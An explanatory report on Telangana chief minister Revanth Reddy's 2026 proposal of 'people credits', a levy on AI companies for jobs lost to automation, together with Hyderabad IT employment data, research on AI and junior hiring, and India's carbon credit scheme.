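# Telangana's Proposal to Tax AI Companies for Lost Jobs

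## What Revanth Reddy proposed on 27 March 2026

On 27 March 2026, A. Revanth Reddy, chief minister of the Indian state of Telangana, proposed charging AI companies so that people who lose their jobs to automation get some compensation. He called the charge "people credits" and modelled it on carbon credits. The proposal was only a few sentences in a video address to a symposium at the Harvard Kennedy School, and he gave no rate, draft law or tax base (the quantity to which a rate would apply, such as revenue or the number of jobs cut). Even so, National Herald's *Telangana* counted the state among the first in India to consider such a tax in public, and the state's capital city depends heavily on office work.

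Telangana became a state in 2014, when India split it off from Andhra Pradesh. As chief minister, Reddy runs the state government roughly as the prime minister runs the national, or Union, government. He belongs to the Indian National Congress, which governs Telangana but is in opposition in the national parliament. His government took office in December 2023, according to South First. The party he defeated, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), is now his main opponent in the state. Telangana projects that its economy will be Rs 19,61,701 crore (a crore is ten million), or a little over $200 billion, in 2026–27, according to PRS Legislative Research, which tracks India's legislatures.

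Hyderabad, the capital, is one of India's big technology cities. Besides Indian software companies, it has Global Capability Centres (GCCs), offices where a multinational does its own software, finance, research or support work instead of paying a contractor. Salman (2026), in *New Telangana GCC policy to focus on AI, space, semiconductors*, put the state's total above 500 in September 2026, after 75 opened in 2025–26, the most in any Indian state. The centres work in IT, pharmaceuticals, healthcare, manufacturing and aerospace, according to NewsMeter's *‘AI a double-edged sword’* (2026). The Siasat Daily's *Telangana CM proposes ‘people credits’ tax on AI firms displacing jobs* reported that Reddy acknowledged Hyderabad is particularly vulnerable because it hosts so many of these centres.

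### A student event at Harvard

Indian reports differed on who ran the symposium. Rediff's *Revanth Reddy to Speak at Harvard AI Symposium Amid Budget Session* (2026), which drew on an X post by the chief minister's office, named Harvard Kennedy School Executive Education, the arm that runs short courses for working officials. The Siasat Daily named much the same organiser after the speech. *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy to Give Keynote at Harvard AI Symposium Virtually*, the news agency ANI's version of the office's press release, credited the school itself and said two student groups had "supported" the event.

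Those two groups were in fact the hosts. On its events page, Harvard Kennedy School (2026) described the event as a "student-led symposium" and listed the AI & Tech Policy Caucus as organiser and the Business and Government Caucus as co-organiser. The page does not mention executive education. In a later interview, Harvard Kennedy School named the four students who led the symposium (Marin Furuyama, Slavina Ancheva, Khelil Belkhodja and Ruxanda Renita) and put attendance at about 200 people from across the university. The interview does not mention Reddy or his tax.

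Reddy himself took a six-day executive education course in leadership at Harvard Kennedy School in January 2026. Devdiscourse's *Harvard Kennedy School invites Revanth Reddy for AI policy symposium* (2026) reported, from an official release, that the organisers invited him in person while he was on campus. Hyderabad News Hunt names Renita among them. The organisers were students, and Reddy spoke at their invitation. Nothing in the university's own account indicates that it had a hand in the proposal, although headlines with "Harvard" in them may suggest that it did.

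He spoke by video because the Telangana assembly was in its budget session. The deputy chief minister had presented the 2026–27 budget on 20 March. The symposium began at 8:30 a.m. in Massachusetts, or 6 p.m. in Hyderabad, which is consistent with Indian reports that he spoke on Friday night.

### The words and the glosses

No full transcript or recording of the speech has turned up. The state's information department posted about it on X the same day, but the excerpt in Hyderabad News Hunt covers only the opening of the post and ends before the proposal. Reddy's wording therefore comes from newspaper reports, which quote him differently.

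National Herald, using copy from the news agency PTI, and A2Z Taxcorp's *Telangana to explore AI tax to offset job losses*, a repost of a Business Standard report, give the same version of Reddy's remarks. In it, he says his government will "try to bring policies similar to those on pollution", under which polluting industries pay for carbon credits. He adds that "we will try to introduce laws" so that AI firms "can be taxed for people credits". He calls it "only fair" that "our companies with trillions of dollars of valuation" should compensate "people and society whose jobs are lost".

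Two of the five reports omit the second "try", which turns a promise to attempt legislation into a promise to legislate. News Arena's *T'gana plans people credits tax on AI firms to offset job losses* (2026) has "we will introduce laws", and Telangana Today's *Revanth Reddy suggests 'people credits' tax on AI companies, draws industry concerns* (2026) has "we will make laws". The News Minute keeps the "try" and extends the quotation to include the purpose, "to compensate those affected by job losses". The cautious wording looks more reliable because three reports have it, and the other two still have a "try" in the preceding clause about policies. It also fits Reddy's position, since he may not have the power to impose the tax.

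The best-known description of the scheme, "a levy for every job displaced by automation", is The Siasat Daily's own wording, not a quotation from Reddy. A levy is any compulsory payment to the state, whether the law treats it as a tax or a fee. If that description were accurate, officials would count lost jobs and charge a set amount for each. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy Proposes People Credits Tax on AI Firms* similarly says highly valued AI companies should pay tax "for the jobs their technologies displace". In NewsMeter's much softer account, AI-driven companies would "contribute towards compensating job losses", which could describe a voluntary fund.

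Reddy's quoted words don't fully support the strongest of these paraphrases. He described the kind of payer and the purpose, and drew an analogy. The charge per job appears only in paraphrase, so nobody should attribute it to him.

### What he left open

A hypothetical case shows how much the proposal leaves out. Suppose a foreign bank runs a global capability centre (GCC) in Hyderabad and buys access to an AI model from an American company. The next year it hires 40 graduates instead of the 100 it would otherwise have hired.

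Reddy's remarks leave unclear who would pay the tax. "AI firms" suggests the AI developer, the company that builds and sells the model. But the developer may have no office in Telangana, and it does not know how many graduates the bank meant to hire. The bank, as the AI user, made the decision and keeps the saved wages, but few people would call a bank an AI firm. The remark about trillions of dollars narrows the candidates to a few very large companies, most of them American, some of which both sell AI and employ people in Hyderabad. "Our companies" is odd in that context, since no Indian company is worth close to a trillion dollars. He may have meant companies that operate in the state, or he may have misspoken.

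It is unclear whether the tax would apply to the developer's Indian revenue, the bank's use of the model or the missing jobs. Each would produce a quite different bill, and taxing missing jobs would require somebody to prove that the other 60 graduates would have been hired. Reddy did not give a rate, or even an order of magnitude for one.

The money would go to "people and society", which might mean cash for the individual, a training fund or the general budget. Paying individuals would be difficult in the example, because none of the 60 graduates knows that he or she is one of the 60. Reddy did not name a law. "We will try to introduce laws" presumably refers to Telangana laws, since he leads only that state's government. He did not address whether a state can legally tax AI companies in this way.

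It is also unclear whether Reddy was proposing a tax or a market in credits. A polluter can buy carbon credits from a cleaner firm, while a tax goes to the government, and Reddy put both into one sentence. "Taxed for people credits" could mean an ordinary tax with a memorable name. It could also mean that companies that cut jobs would buy credits from companies that hire, though nothing else in the reports of the speech points to such a market.

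A harder problem than these gaps is that the speech makes conflicting claims about whether AI destroys jobs. National Herald reports Reddy as saying that AI will change what doctors, lawyers, architects, writers and policymakers do "instead of replacing them". In A2Z Taxcorp's text, he also argues from history that machines eased manual work and did not replace it. If AI replaces nobody, it is unclear what the compensation is for. But Reddy also warned that entry-level hiring could fall while output rises, and The News Minute quotes him as saying that "higher productivity can be achieved by using a smaller workforce".

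The statements are consistent if professions survive AI but become harder to enter. For example, a senior lawyer might keep her job and do more with a good AI system, while her firm hires two juniors instead of five. Most of the harm would then fall on people who never had a job to lose, and a tax that compensates people "whose jobs are lost" would not help them. "Displacement" can cover both employees who are laid off and applicants who are never hired, so a workable scheme would have to specify which group it is for. If Reddy's forecast is right, the second group matters more, but it is also much harder to count.

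### An invitation to the companies he would tax

Most of Reddy's speech laid out an economic strategy for a state that expects AI to disrupt its main city. Deccan Chronicle put people credits "at the heart" of his proposal, but the idea gets one sentence near the end of Hyderabad News Hunt's summary, after data centres and tourism.

As part of the proposal, Reddy promised a large system for training and retraining workers, in partnership with foreign universities, including Harvard. Deccan Chronicle reported that he meant it particularly for those in entry-level and cognitive roles, whose prospects he had just described as shrinking.

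Another proposal was to expand work that would be harder for AI to take over. He listed tourism, green energy, electric vehicles, infrastructure, and manufacturing for companies that want a second base outside China, a policy known as "China+1". The News Minute reported that the state would expand these industries "on a war footing" to create more "blue-collar work that AI cannot replace". The plan assumes that robots will keep lagging behind software, and he gave no argument for this in the passages that newspapers quoted. But in a speech in Delhi five weeks earlier, he had warned that AI combined with robotics has both physical and mental capabilities.

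Reddy also promoted AI City, a district planned to specialise in AI within Bharat Future City, the new town Telangana is building on the outskirts of Hyderabad. He described the district as a one-stop location for GCCs that develop or apply AI, with data centres that run on green energy. He closed by saying that Hyderabad already hosts more than 100 Fortune 500 companies and inviting investors to bring their AI, energy and infrastructure projects. After the speech he posted on X about Future City, AI City, reskilling and a "global AI hub powered by talent". According to News Arena, he also invited global investors there and presented people credits as a way to keep AI development responsible and inclusive.

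Reddy's speech welcomed AI companies but also treated them as owing money for lost jobs. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because governments often tax industries they want, and a place with real advantages can charge for them. But Reddy gave no sign of which position would prevail if a large investor objected.

### Five weeks earlier, a request to count the losses

Reddy had raised the idea behind people credits before Harvard, in a keynote on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that the Union government hosted in Delhi. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote Address_Revanth Reddy_Chief Minister Telangana* (2026) is rough, with repeated lines and a moderator who appears to get his name wrong, but the passage on jobs is clear: "we have to put a system to estimate job losses because of AI". He added that India "cannot delay this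 anymore" and must invest massively in reskilling people who lose their jobs. Deccan Chronicle's *CM Calls For AI War Room With Centre, States Support* (2026) reported this as a call for a nationwide assessment.

The request was one item on a long list, most of which he addressed to the Union government:

- a "war room" in which the Union and the states would follow AI developments together, possibly in Hyderabad
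- an AI university for original research
- Indian-made chips, and a secure supply of rare minerals
- a fund for start-ups, and a start-up village in Telangana
- an AI summit every six months
- an AI ministry in Delhi and in each state, to help make laws against misuse
- a national AI council on the pattern of the GST Council, where the Union and the states settle the goods and services tax together

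The February proposal was to measure job losses and retrain people at public expense, and the transcript doesn't mention a tax on AI companies. In March, Reddy proposed that the companies pay part of the cost.

It makes sense to estimate how many jobs have been lost before taxing companies for them. But Reddy asked for a national estimate and proposed a state tax, and in the March reports he doesn't say what figures Telangana would use until the national ones exist. He could have announced a count for Hyderabad alone, since its GCCs are few enough to survey. That count would have been useful even without a tax.

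### The reaction

The next day, 28 March, Telangana Today reported "concern and confusion" in the technology industry and listed three objections: other countries offer AI companies incentives, a special tax could drive investment to rival Indian states, and a state government may not be able to impose one. These objections are serious, but the report attributes them to "experts", "analysts" and "industry observers" without naming a single person or company. It therefore shows which objections came to mind first, but not how many people in the industry held them or whether any company with money at stake had raised them with the government.

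Searches found no response to the proposal from the BRS, the state's IT minister or Nasscom, the association of India's technology companies. The searches did not cover trade unions, so a union may have supported or opposed it.

Six days before the speech, the BRS's working president, K.T. Rama Rao, said the government had admitted in the assembly that IT employment in Hyderabad was falling. ANI's *KTR slams Telangana govt over alleged decline of IT jobs in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that he asked whether AI or an "inefficient" administration had made the claims. Telangana Today's *Dasoju Sravan accuses Congress of hurting Telangana’s IT sector* (2026) reports that in July Dasoju Sravan, another BRS politician, cited an official admission of 7,000 lost IT jobs and alleged that the true figure was nearly 1.2 lakh (120,000). He also blamed Reddy for about 20,000 jobs that he said Hyderabad lost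 when Cognizant, an IT services company, moved a planned expansion to Visakhapatnam in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. That report does not mention the people-credits tax, although it would have been an obvious thing to criticise.

Sravan's figures come from an opponent, but they are part of an argument about disappearing IT jobs that was already running in Telangana before Reddy spoke to Harvard. The opposition blamed bad government, which gave Reddy a reason to point to AI and to companies worth trillions. This is a guess about motive, and the February keynote counts somewhat against it, since he had raised AI job losses a month before Rama Rao's attack.

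### From the "AI storm" to the investment summit

Reddy came closest to returning to the subject on 19 June 2026, at a stadium in Hyderabad, where he launched the distribution of school kits to 27.5 lakh students. *AI storm leaving millions of people unemployed* (Lasania, 2026) reports him as saying that an "AI storm" is already putting millions out of work, while *AI Storm Will Hit Lakhs Of Jobseekers* (Dammala, 2026) reports a warning about what could happen. Both versions are more pessimistic than his remarks in March, when he said AI would change professions without replacing them.

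The remedy had changed too. Reddy, who holds the education portfolio himself, spoke of Rs 26,000 crore for education, about 8.5 percent of the budget. He also spoke of a skills university, upgraded industrial training institutes, and German and Japanese lessons for young people who might find work abroad. Lasania's account mentions no levy on AI companies. Reddy did not bring back people credits, though a speech about millions of unemployed people was a natural occasion to do so.

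His ministers and his investment schedule stayed on the same course. In August the IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, offered upskilling as the answer to worries about automation. ANI's *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era* (2026) reports his claim that the state had gained over 1.5 lakh high-value technology jobs in two and a half years, and his view that some unskilled workers may lose out while total employment grows. That is hard to reconcile with the storm the chief minister described. It is also the opposite of what Sravan had claimed three weeks earlier, and neither man's figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated.

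The next day Reddy met the economist Arvind Subramanian to discuss the state's finances. AI came up as a tool for tax collection. ThePrint's *Telangana govt to use AI to plug GST leakages, boost revenue* (2026) describes a plan to use it against evasion of the goods and services tax.

The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that in September he welcomed a one-gigawatt data centre from the Tata group, a Rs 70,000 crore investment with 7,000 jobs, and said it would increase blue-collar employment. That is Rs 10 crore, or about a million dollars, per job, so data centres will not absorb many of the people who lose their jobs to AI. The same month, the state was preparing a new GCC policy, which Salman describes as a move away from broad incentives towards support for frontier technologies, including AI.

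By the autumn Reddy was reassuring investors. At the end of October, while promoting the state's coming investment summit, he promised industrialists full protection and said he would remove any obstacles they faced, according to Andhrajyothy. On 20 November Sridhar Babu pitched Hyderabad to international partners as a global AI hub, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Pitches Hyderabad As Global AI Hub* (2026).

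No bill, committee or budget item for people credits has come to light, and a news search for the phrase from July to early December 2026 returns ten stories, none of them about the proposal. The press would almost certainly have noticed a bill to tax AI companies, because it would have to go before the assembly. A committee could exist without press coverage, since a department can set one up by internal order, and the search for one was incomplete. The lack of a budget item is the weakest evidence of inaction, because the 2026–27 budget came out a week before the speech. The first regular budget that could include people credits is the one for 2027–28, due in early 2027.

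## What is known about AI and jobs in Hyderabad

Telangana had 9.39 lakh (939,000) IT workers in 2024–25, according to the state's Socio-Economic Outlook, as reported in News Arena's *T'gana IT exports touch ₹3.13 lakh cr amid services sector surge* (2026). If people credits covered only technology employees, at most that many people could claim them. A scheme that also covered lawyers, architects or graduates who never find a first job could reach many more people, but there is no official count of them.

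GCCs probably account for about a third of these jobs. In March 2026 the IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, said that nearly 400 centres in Hyderabad employed more than three lakh professionals. The state had over 500 centres by September, so the number of staff has presumably grown. It is unclear how many of them the state counts as IT workers, since its definition may exclude a drug company's research staff or a bank's accountants.

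The total kept rising until recently. It went from 3.23 lakh jobs in 2014 to 9.05 lakh in 2022–23, according to the IT department's annual report, cited by Deccan Herald. The next year it was 9.46 lakh, according to an official release in South First's *Telangana IT exports up 11% to touch ₹2.68 lakh crore* (2024). The latest figure is about 7,000 lower, a fall of less than 1 percent.

The two counts are for 2023–24 and 2024–25, so the fall had already happened by March 2025, although K.T. Rama Rao of the opposition BRS described it as a fall between 2023 and 2026. No official count for 2025–26 has been found, so the figures don't cover the period in which AI improved most. The 2024–25 figure is also uncertain. Hyderabad Mail's coverage of the state budget put it at just over 9.33 lakh, and the gap between that and 9.39 lakh is almost as large as the fall that politicians are arguing about.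 An opinion article in South First claimed more than 10.2 lakh for the same year.

Telangana's IT exports rose 16.6 percent in the year that employment fell, and exports per worker rose from about Rs 28 lakh to Rs 33 lakh. AI could have contributed to the increase per worker, but so could a weaker rupee, a shift to better-paid work or more use of contract staff. These effects can't be separated using the state's figures.

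### Two accounts from one government

In August 2026, Sridhar Babu claimed 1.5 lakh new technology jobs in two and a half years, a much more hopeful picture than the chief minister's warning of an "AI storm". The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *JLL Opens 1.2 Lakh Sq Ft GCC in Hyderabad* (2026) gives the same number of jobs, but over 20 months.

Neither version fits the official count if the jobs are a net gain. The sector had about 9.46 lakh workers in early 2024 and slightly fewer in March 2025. To reach a net gain of 1.5 lakh by August 2026, it would have had to add more than that number in the last 17 months. In 2023–24, a year of growth, it added about 40,000. The minister was probably counting posts that companies had opened or promised, without subtracting the ones that closed.

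In *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era*, Sridhar Babu said that most of the existing workforce does coding, and he linked any job losses to companies that do too little retraining. This puts the responsibility on employers that use AI, whereas Reddy had put it on AI companies. The two men also measure job gains and losses differently. Sridhar Babu was counting jobs that had opened, while Reddy was mostly predicting who would fail to find one. Both could be right, but a government that wanted to tax AI companies for lost jobs would have to choose one measure.

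Meanwhile, the state wants more of these jobs. In November, Telangana's IT minister set a target of 100 new global capability centres (GCCs) in Hyderabad within a year, according to Daily Pioneer's *Hyderabad targets 100 new GCCs within a year, says Telangana IT Minister* (2026).

### The large IT employers

More recent numbers come from the quarterly headcounts of India's five largest IT services companies: Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. These headcounts cover all their offices in India and abroad, so they indicate the industry's direction but can't be used to calculate a figure for Hyderabad.

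The five companies' combined headcount fell by 7,389 in the financial year 2025–26, which ended in March, after rising by 12,718 the year before, according to IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*. TCS accounted for all of the fall, shrinking from 607,979 employees to 584,519, as The Wire reported and TCS (2026) confirmed in its results release. The other four companies' combined headcount grew by about 16,000.

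TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told the news site Moneycontrol in July 2025 that the company was cutting people because it could not match their skills to projects, not because of productivity gains from AI. Press reports put the planned layoffs at about 12,000, roughly half of the eventual fall in headcount. The head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, later said that the restructuring did not explain the whole decline, according to Telecomlive's *As TCS headcount falls by 23,000-plus, HR head ‘clarifies’*. People Matters' *TCS workforce shrinks by 24,000 in FY26, says layoffs over* also cites tighter rules on time spent between client projects and voluntary departures, mostly from middle and senior roles. Analysts cited by The Wire point to weak demand since 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed.

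Hiring then recovered. The five companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Most of the increase was again at TCS, which added 13,537 people and reached 598,056, about 10,000 fewer than in March 2025. Infosys had lost more than 8,400 people in the first three months of 2026 (Business Today, 2026). It had 332,542 employees at the end of September, 551 more than a year earlier, according to the company fact sheet cited in EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Wipro shrank in the September quarter.

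Entry-level hiring did not move in line with total headcount. Indian companies call new graduates in their first job "freshers". Kunnumal said in April that TCS had taken on 44,000 trainees in 2025–26, the year its workforce shrank by 23,460, and was on track for about 40,000 a year. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS made 25,000 offers for 2026–27, that about 24,000 of those freshers had joined by the end of September, and that the year's campus hiring was in its last stage. Business Standard also gives 25,000 as the company's expected total. If TCS stops there, it will have cut its graduate intake by 43 percent in a year when its workforce was growing again.

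The evidence from the other companies is less clear. Infosys had hired 8,000 freshers by September towards a target of 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000, though it said it would hire faster and at least match the previous year's 7,500.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that the worst-hit employees had five to twelve years' experience. They work in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, where AI reduces routine work, and companies are replacing only some of the people they lay off. Sharma estimated that jobs in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering were growing at about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring as a whole was down 3 percent. Reddy's forecast, by contrast, was about entry-level posts, and a compensation scheme for young applicants would do little for these mid-career workers.

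Another staffing firm, Xpheno, found a 3 percent fall in headcount at major IT companies in 2026, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This seems to contradict the companies' own totals, but the report concerns IT and engineering roles, so the two figures may cover different groups of employees.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

AI is one of several pressures on these companies. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitics alongside AI, which lets clients demand lower prices. This price pressure affects jobs indirectly. A client who expects AI to save 20 percent of the work may ask for a 20 percent discount before the supplier has saved anything, and the supplier may freeze hiring to protect its margin.

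The growth of GCCs, the offices that multinationals run in India, is another explanation, and for Hyderabad perhaps the most important. India's software services exports grew 12.8 percent in 2025–26, while revenue at the ten largest listed IT companies grew 3.6 percent, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). Those companies' revenue was equivalent to 71.9 percent of the exports in 2017–18 and 45.8 percent in 2025–26. One possible reason is that multinationals now do more of the work in their GCCs. The ratio began falling well before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started the decline. Hyderabad has many GCCs, so some of the jobs that TCS or Infosys no longer offers may be reappearing in them.

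Observers also disagree about whether the industry still needs more people to grow. Nasscom wrote in November 2026 that growth "is decoupling from increase in headcount", as reported in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). A month earlier, Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that the relationship was "largely still linear", because headcount was growing by 3 to 4 percent and revenue by 2 to 4 percent. On those figures, Vasu has the better case for now, but Nasscom may prove right about the next few years.

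### What researchers have found

The Indian research consists mainly of surveys and market analysis. For *AI and Jobs*, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (2026), a Delhi think tank, surveyed about 650 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. It found a modest slowdown in hiring, mostly at entry level, while demand for more experienced staff held up. A survey like this can reach smaller firms that don't publish headcounts, but it relies on managers knowing why they hired fewer people. The work was also supported by OpenAI, which would be an obvious target for people credits.

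Nasscom's November report forecasts AI's effects on the industry by type of work. Nasscom expects AI to shrink the market for call centres and for routine software maintenance, which would affect entry-level roles. It expects growth in cybersecurity, AI infrastructure and custom software for small businesses that previously could not afford any. The report helps identify the jobs at risk, but it is about revenue more than workers, and new revenue from cybersecurity doesn't show that a former call-centre employee will get a job there.

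The strongest evidence on young workers comes from American payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to mid-2025, to track employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was absent where they mostly use it as an aid.

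The comparison is between workers in the same firm, so it accounts for anything that affects the whole firm, such as a lost contract. It is less able to rule out causes that affect junior programmers in particular. Technology companies hired far too many of them during the pandemic, and some American firms moved junior work abroad. Offshoring matters a great deal for Hyderabad, because a junior post cut in Texas may reappear in a GCC in the city.

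*Labor market impacts of AI*, a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at the AI company Anthropic, disputes part of this picture. It combined data on what people use AI for with the US government's household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that young people were entering exposed occupations about 14 percent more slowly, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The household survey covers far fewer people than ADP's records, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

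These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because unemployment could stay flat while entry-level jobs disappear. Graduates who fail to get a programming job don't count as unemployed if they work in a shop or stay at university for another year. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but they don't establish that the same has happened in Hyderabad.

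### Why displaced jobs are hard to count

Hiring that never happens leaves no record, so it can only be estimated by comparing actual employment with what it would have been without AI. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. Telangana's IT sector added about 41,000 jobs in 2023–24, then shrank by 7,000 in 2024–25. If officials assume that employment would otherwise have stayed flat, the shortfall in 2024–25 is 7,000 jobs. If they assume that it would have grown as much as the year before, the shortfall is about 48,000. If they assume the average growth of the nine years to 2023, about 65,000 jobs a year, it is around 72,000. None of these estimates separates the effect of AI from other causes.

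Layoffs leave a record, but the employer supplies the reason. A company may blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to weak sales, or deny that AI played any part to avoid a fight with its staff. If employers had to pay a tax for each job lost to AI, none would volunteer AI as the reason, and many would probably cite "skill mismatch" instead.

Work also moves between companies. When the food company Mars opened a GCC in Hyderabad in November 2026, it started with over 525 "Genpact colleagues", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sridhar Babu Inaugurates Mars Global Capability Centre in Hyderabad* (2026). If those people already did Mars's work for Genpact, an outsourcing company, the opening created few new jobs, although Mars plans to grow to 1,000 employees there. A naive count could record hundreds of jobs gained at Mars and, if the staff later change employer, hundreds lost at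 Genpact.

Payroll numbers can also miss contract workers. IT contract staffing in India grew 10.1 percent in 2025–26, while permanent employment grew 2.3 percent, according to IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). TCS said it was also using more subcontractors. A company's payroll shrinks in much the same way whether it replaces permanent staff with contractors or with AI.

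Finally, AI creates some jobs. Take again the hypothetical bank that hires 40 graduates instead of 100. Suppose it began the year with 1,000 employees and also hires engineers to build and check its AI systems:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Employees who leave | 60 | 60 |
| Graduates hired | 100 | 40 |
| Experienced specialists hired | 20 | 50 |
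| Employees at the end of the year | 1,060 | 1,030 |

The bank's headcount rises by 30 and it lays nobody off because of AI, but AI has displaced 60 entry-level posts and created 30 specialist ones. A tax on falling headcount would collect nothing from this bank. A tax on net displacement would charge it for 30 jobs, and a tax on lost graduate posts would charge it for 60. The last two taxes depend on the "Without AI" column, which exists only in the bank's plans, if at all. After a year or two of the tax, the bank would have good reason to plan for 40 graduates from the start.

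TCS's figures for 2026 look a little like the right-hand column, with a growing workforce and fewer graduates hired. But TCS's reasons are unknown, and it may have needed fewer trainees after taking on 44,000 the year before.

### Studies of older AI

AI is also improving faster than researchers can study it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

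The payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and Telangana's latest official count both end before the first of those dates. The Indian think tank finished its survey only three months after that date. All three cover a period when AI could rarely complete a professional's project alone. A finding of little or no effect from that period is therefore weak evidence about 2027, and the 13 percent fall among young Americans may well understate how much today's systems can reduce junior hiring.

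Employment won't necessarily follow the index. A freelance project has a clear brief and an end, while much of the work in a bank's GCC involves old software, security rules and colleagues who have to approve each change. Companies also take time to reorganise. The five IT employers were still adding staff in September 2026, when models were already far better than a year earlier, which counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but that was before Claude Fable 5.2. The count of job losses that Reddy asked the Union government for in February would have to be repeated at least every few months to be of much use in setting a tax.

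## India's carbon credit scheme as a model for "people credits"

Reddy modeled people credits on carbon credits, which also depend on regular measurement. The Union government has spent more than three years setting up a carbon credit market. It created the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme in June 2023, and the Bureau of Energy Efficiency (BEE), an agency under the Ministry of Power, runs the scheme.

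The scheme has a voluntary side, in which companies without a target can earn credits for projects that cut emissions, and a compulsory side for heavy industry. Reddy must have meant the compulsory side, because Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Explores ‘People Credit’ On AI Firms Over Job Losses* reports him speaking of polluting industries that "have to buy carbon credits".

### How a plant earns or owes credits

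The compulsory part of the scheme covers about 750 plants in nine industries: aluminium, cement, chlor-alkali (chlorine and caustic soda), fertiliser, iron and steel, paper, petrochemicals, oil refining and textiles. It leaves out thermal power stations, which produce roughly 40 percent of India's emissions.

Each plant has its own target, set in tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of product, such as a tonne of cement. Under the Bureau of Energy Efficiency's *Detailed Procedure for Compliance Mechanism under CCTS* (2024), technical committees consider what the plant emitted in a baseline year, how far it lags behind the cleanest plant of its type, and what cleaner technology would cost. The Ministry of Power then recommends a target to the environment ministry, which makes it binding for each year of a period that typically lasts three years. Because the target is a ratio, a plant that increases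 production can meet it and still emit more than before. The European Union, by contrast, caps total emissions.

The Indian targets are mild. The research group Climate Risk Horizons estimates that steel, cement and aluminium plants have to cut only 2 to 5 percent by 2026–27, as Banerjee reports in *India's carbon market targets too weak to drive industrial transformation*. In their Business Standard column *India's carbon credit market needs liquidity and credible price signals* (2026), Ajay Tyagi and Diya Shah object that plants with poor records got softer targets than their cleaner competitors.

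A plant calculates most of its emissions from the fuel it burns. For example, it multiplies the quantity of coal by the energy in each tonne and by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. Staff have to sample solid fuel for every 20,000 tonnes, and at least once a month. An outside laboratory also tests samples monthly to check the plant's results. If the two sets of results differ by more than a set margin, the plant has to add the difference to its figure.

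Purchased electricity counts too, but BEE holds the emissions figure for grid power at its baseline value, so a plant is rewarded only for changes it makes itself and not for a cleaner national grid.

The plant submits a report, checked by an accredited verification agency, within four months of the end of the year. The plant appoints the agency, which is an obvious weakness, but the rules limit what a friendly agency can overlook. Its staff must visit the site at least once and treat errors above 2 percent of reported emissions as material. An auditor from outside the team then reviews the work. BEE can also order a second agency to repeat the check, up to a year after the report or six months after it issues the credits, whichever is later.

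The number of credits follows from a short formula, in which one credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide:

credits earned = (target emissions per unit − actual emissions per unit) × units produced

Two hypothetical cement plants each produce a million tonnes a year and have a target of 0.60 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. The cleaner plant emits 0.57 and earns 30,000 credits, which BEE issues free. The dirtier plant emits 0.62 and owes 20,000 credits. It can use credits saved from an earlier year or buy them from a plant such as the cleaner one.

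If the plant does neither, the Central Pollution Control Board charges it twice that year's average trading price for credits, according to a summary of the October 2025 rules by the advisory firm Corporate Professionals (2025). The plant has 90 days to pay, and the money goes into a separate account for the scheme's purposes, according to the law firm India Law.

### More than three years without a trade

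Trading is behind schedule. S&P Global interviewed Saurabh Diddi, the BEE director who designed the scheme, and its *India’s carbon credits banking limit to be announced soon* (2025) gave October 2026 as a possible date for the first trades. A year later, Business Standard's *The hazy road to Antalya* (2026) reported that Diddi expected most industries to start by the end of 2027.

The rules for the market are mostly in place. In early 2026 the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission issued regulations under which companies will trade on India's power exchanges, with separate markets for the compulsory and voluntary parts of the scheme, according to Renewable Watch's *CERC notifies regulations for carbon credit trading framework* (2026). But on 19 October BEE was still consulting on how transactions would work. Its draft would ban the resale of purchased credits, private deals between companies,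 and transfers between industries. There was no sign of trading or a market price at that point, according to *India’s draft carbon-credit procedure draws a line on resale* (2026) from Makhana Mornings, a small outlet.

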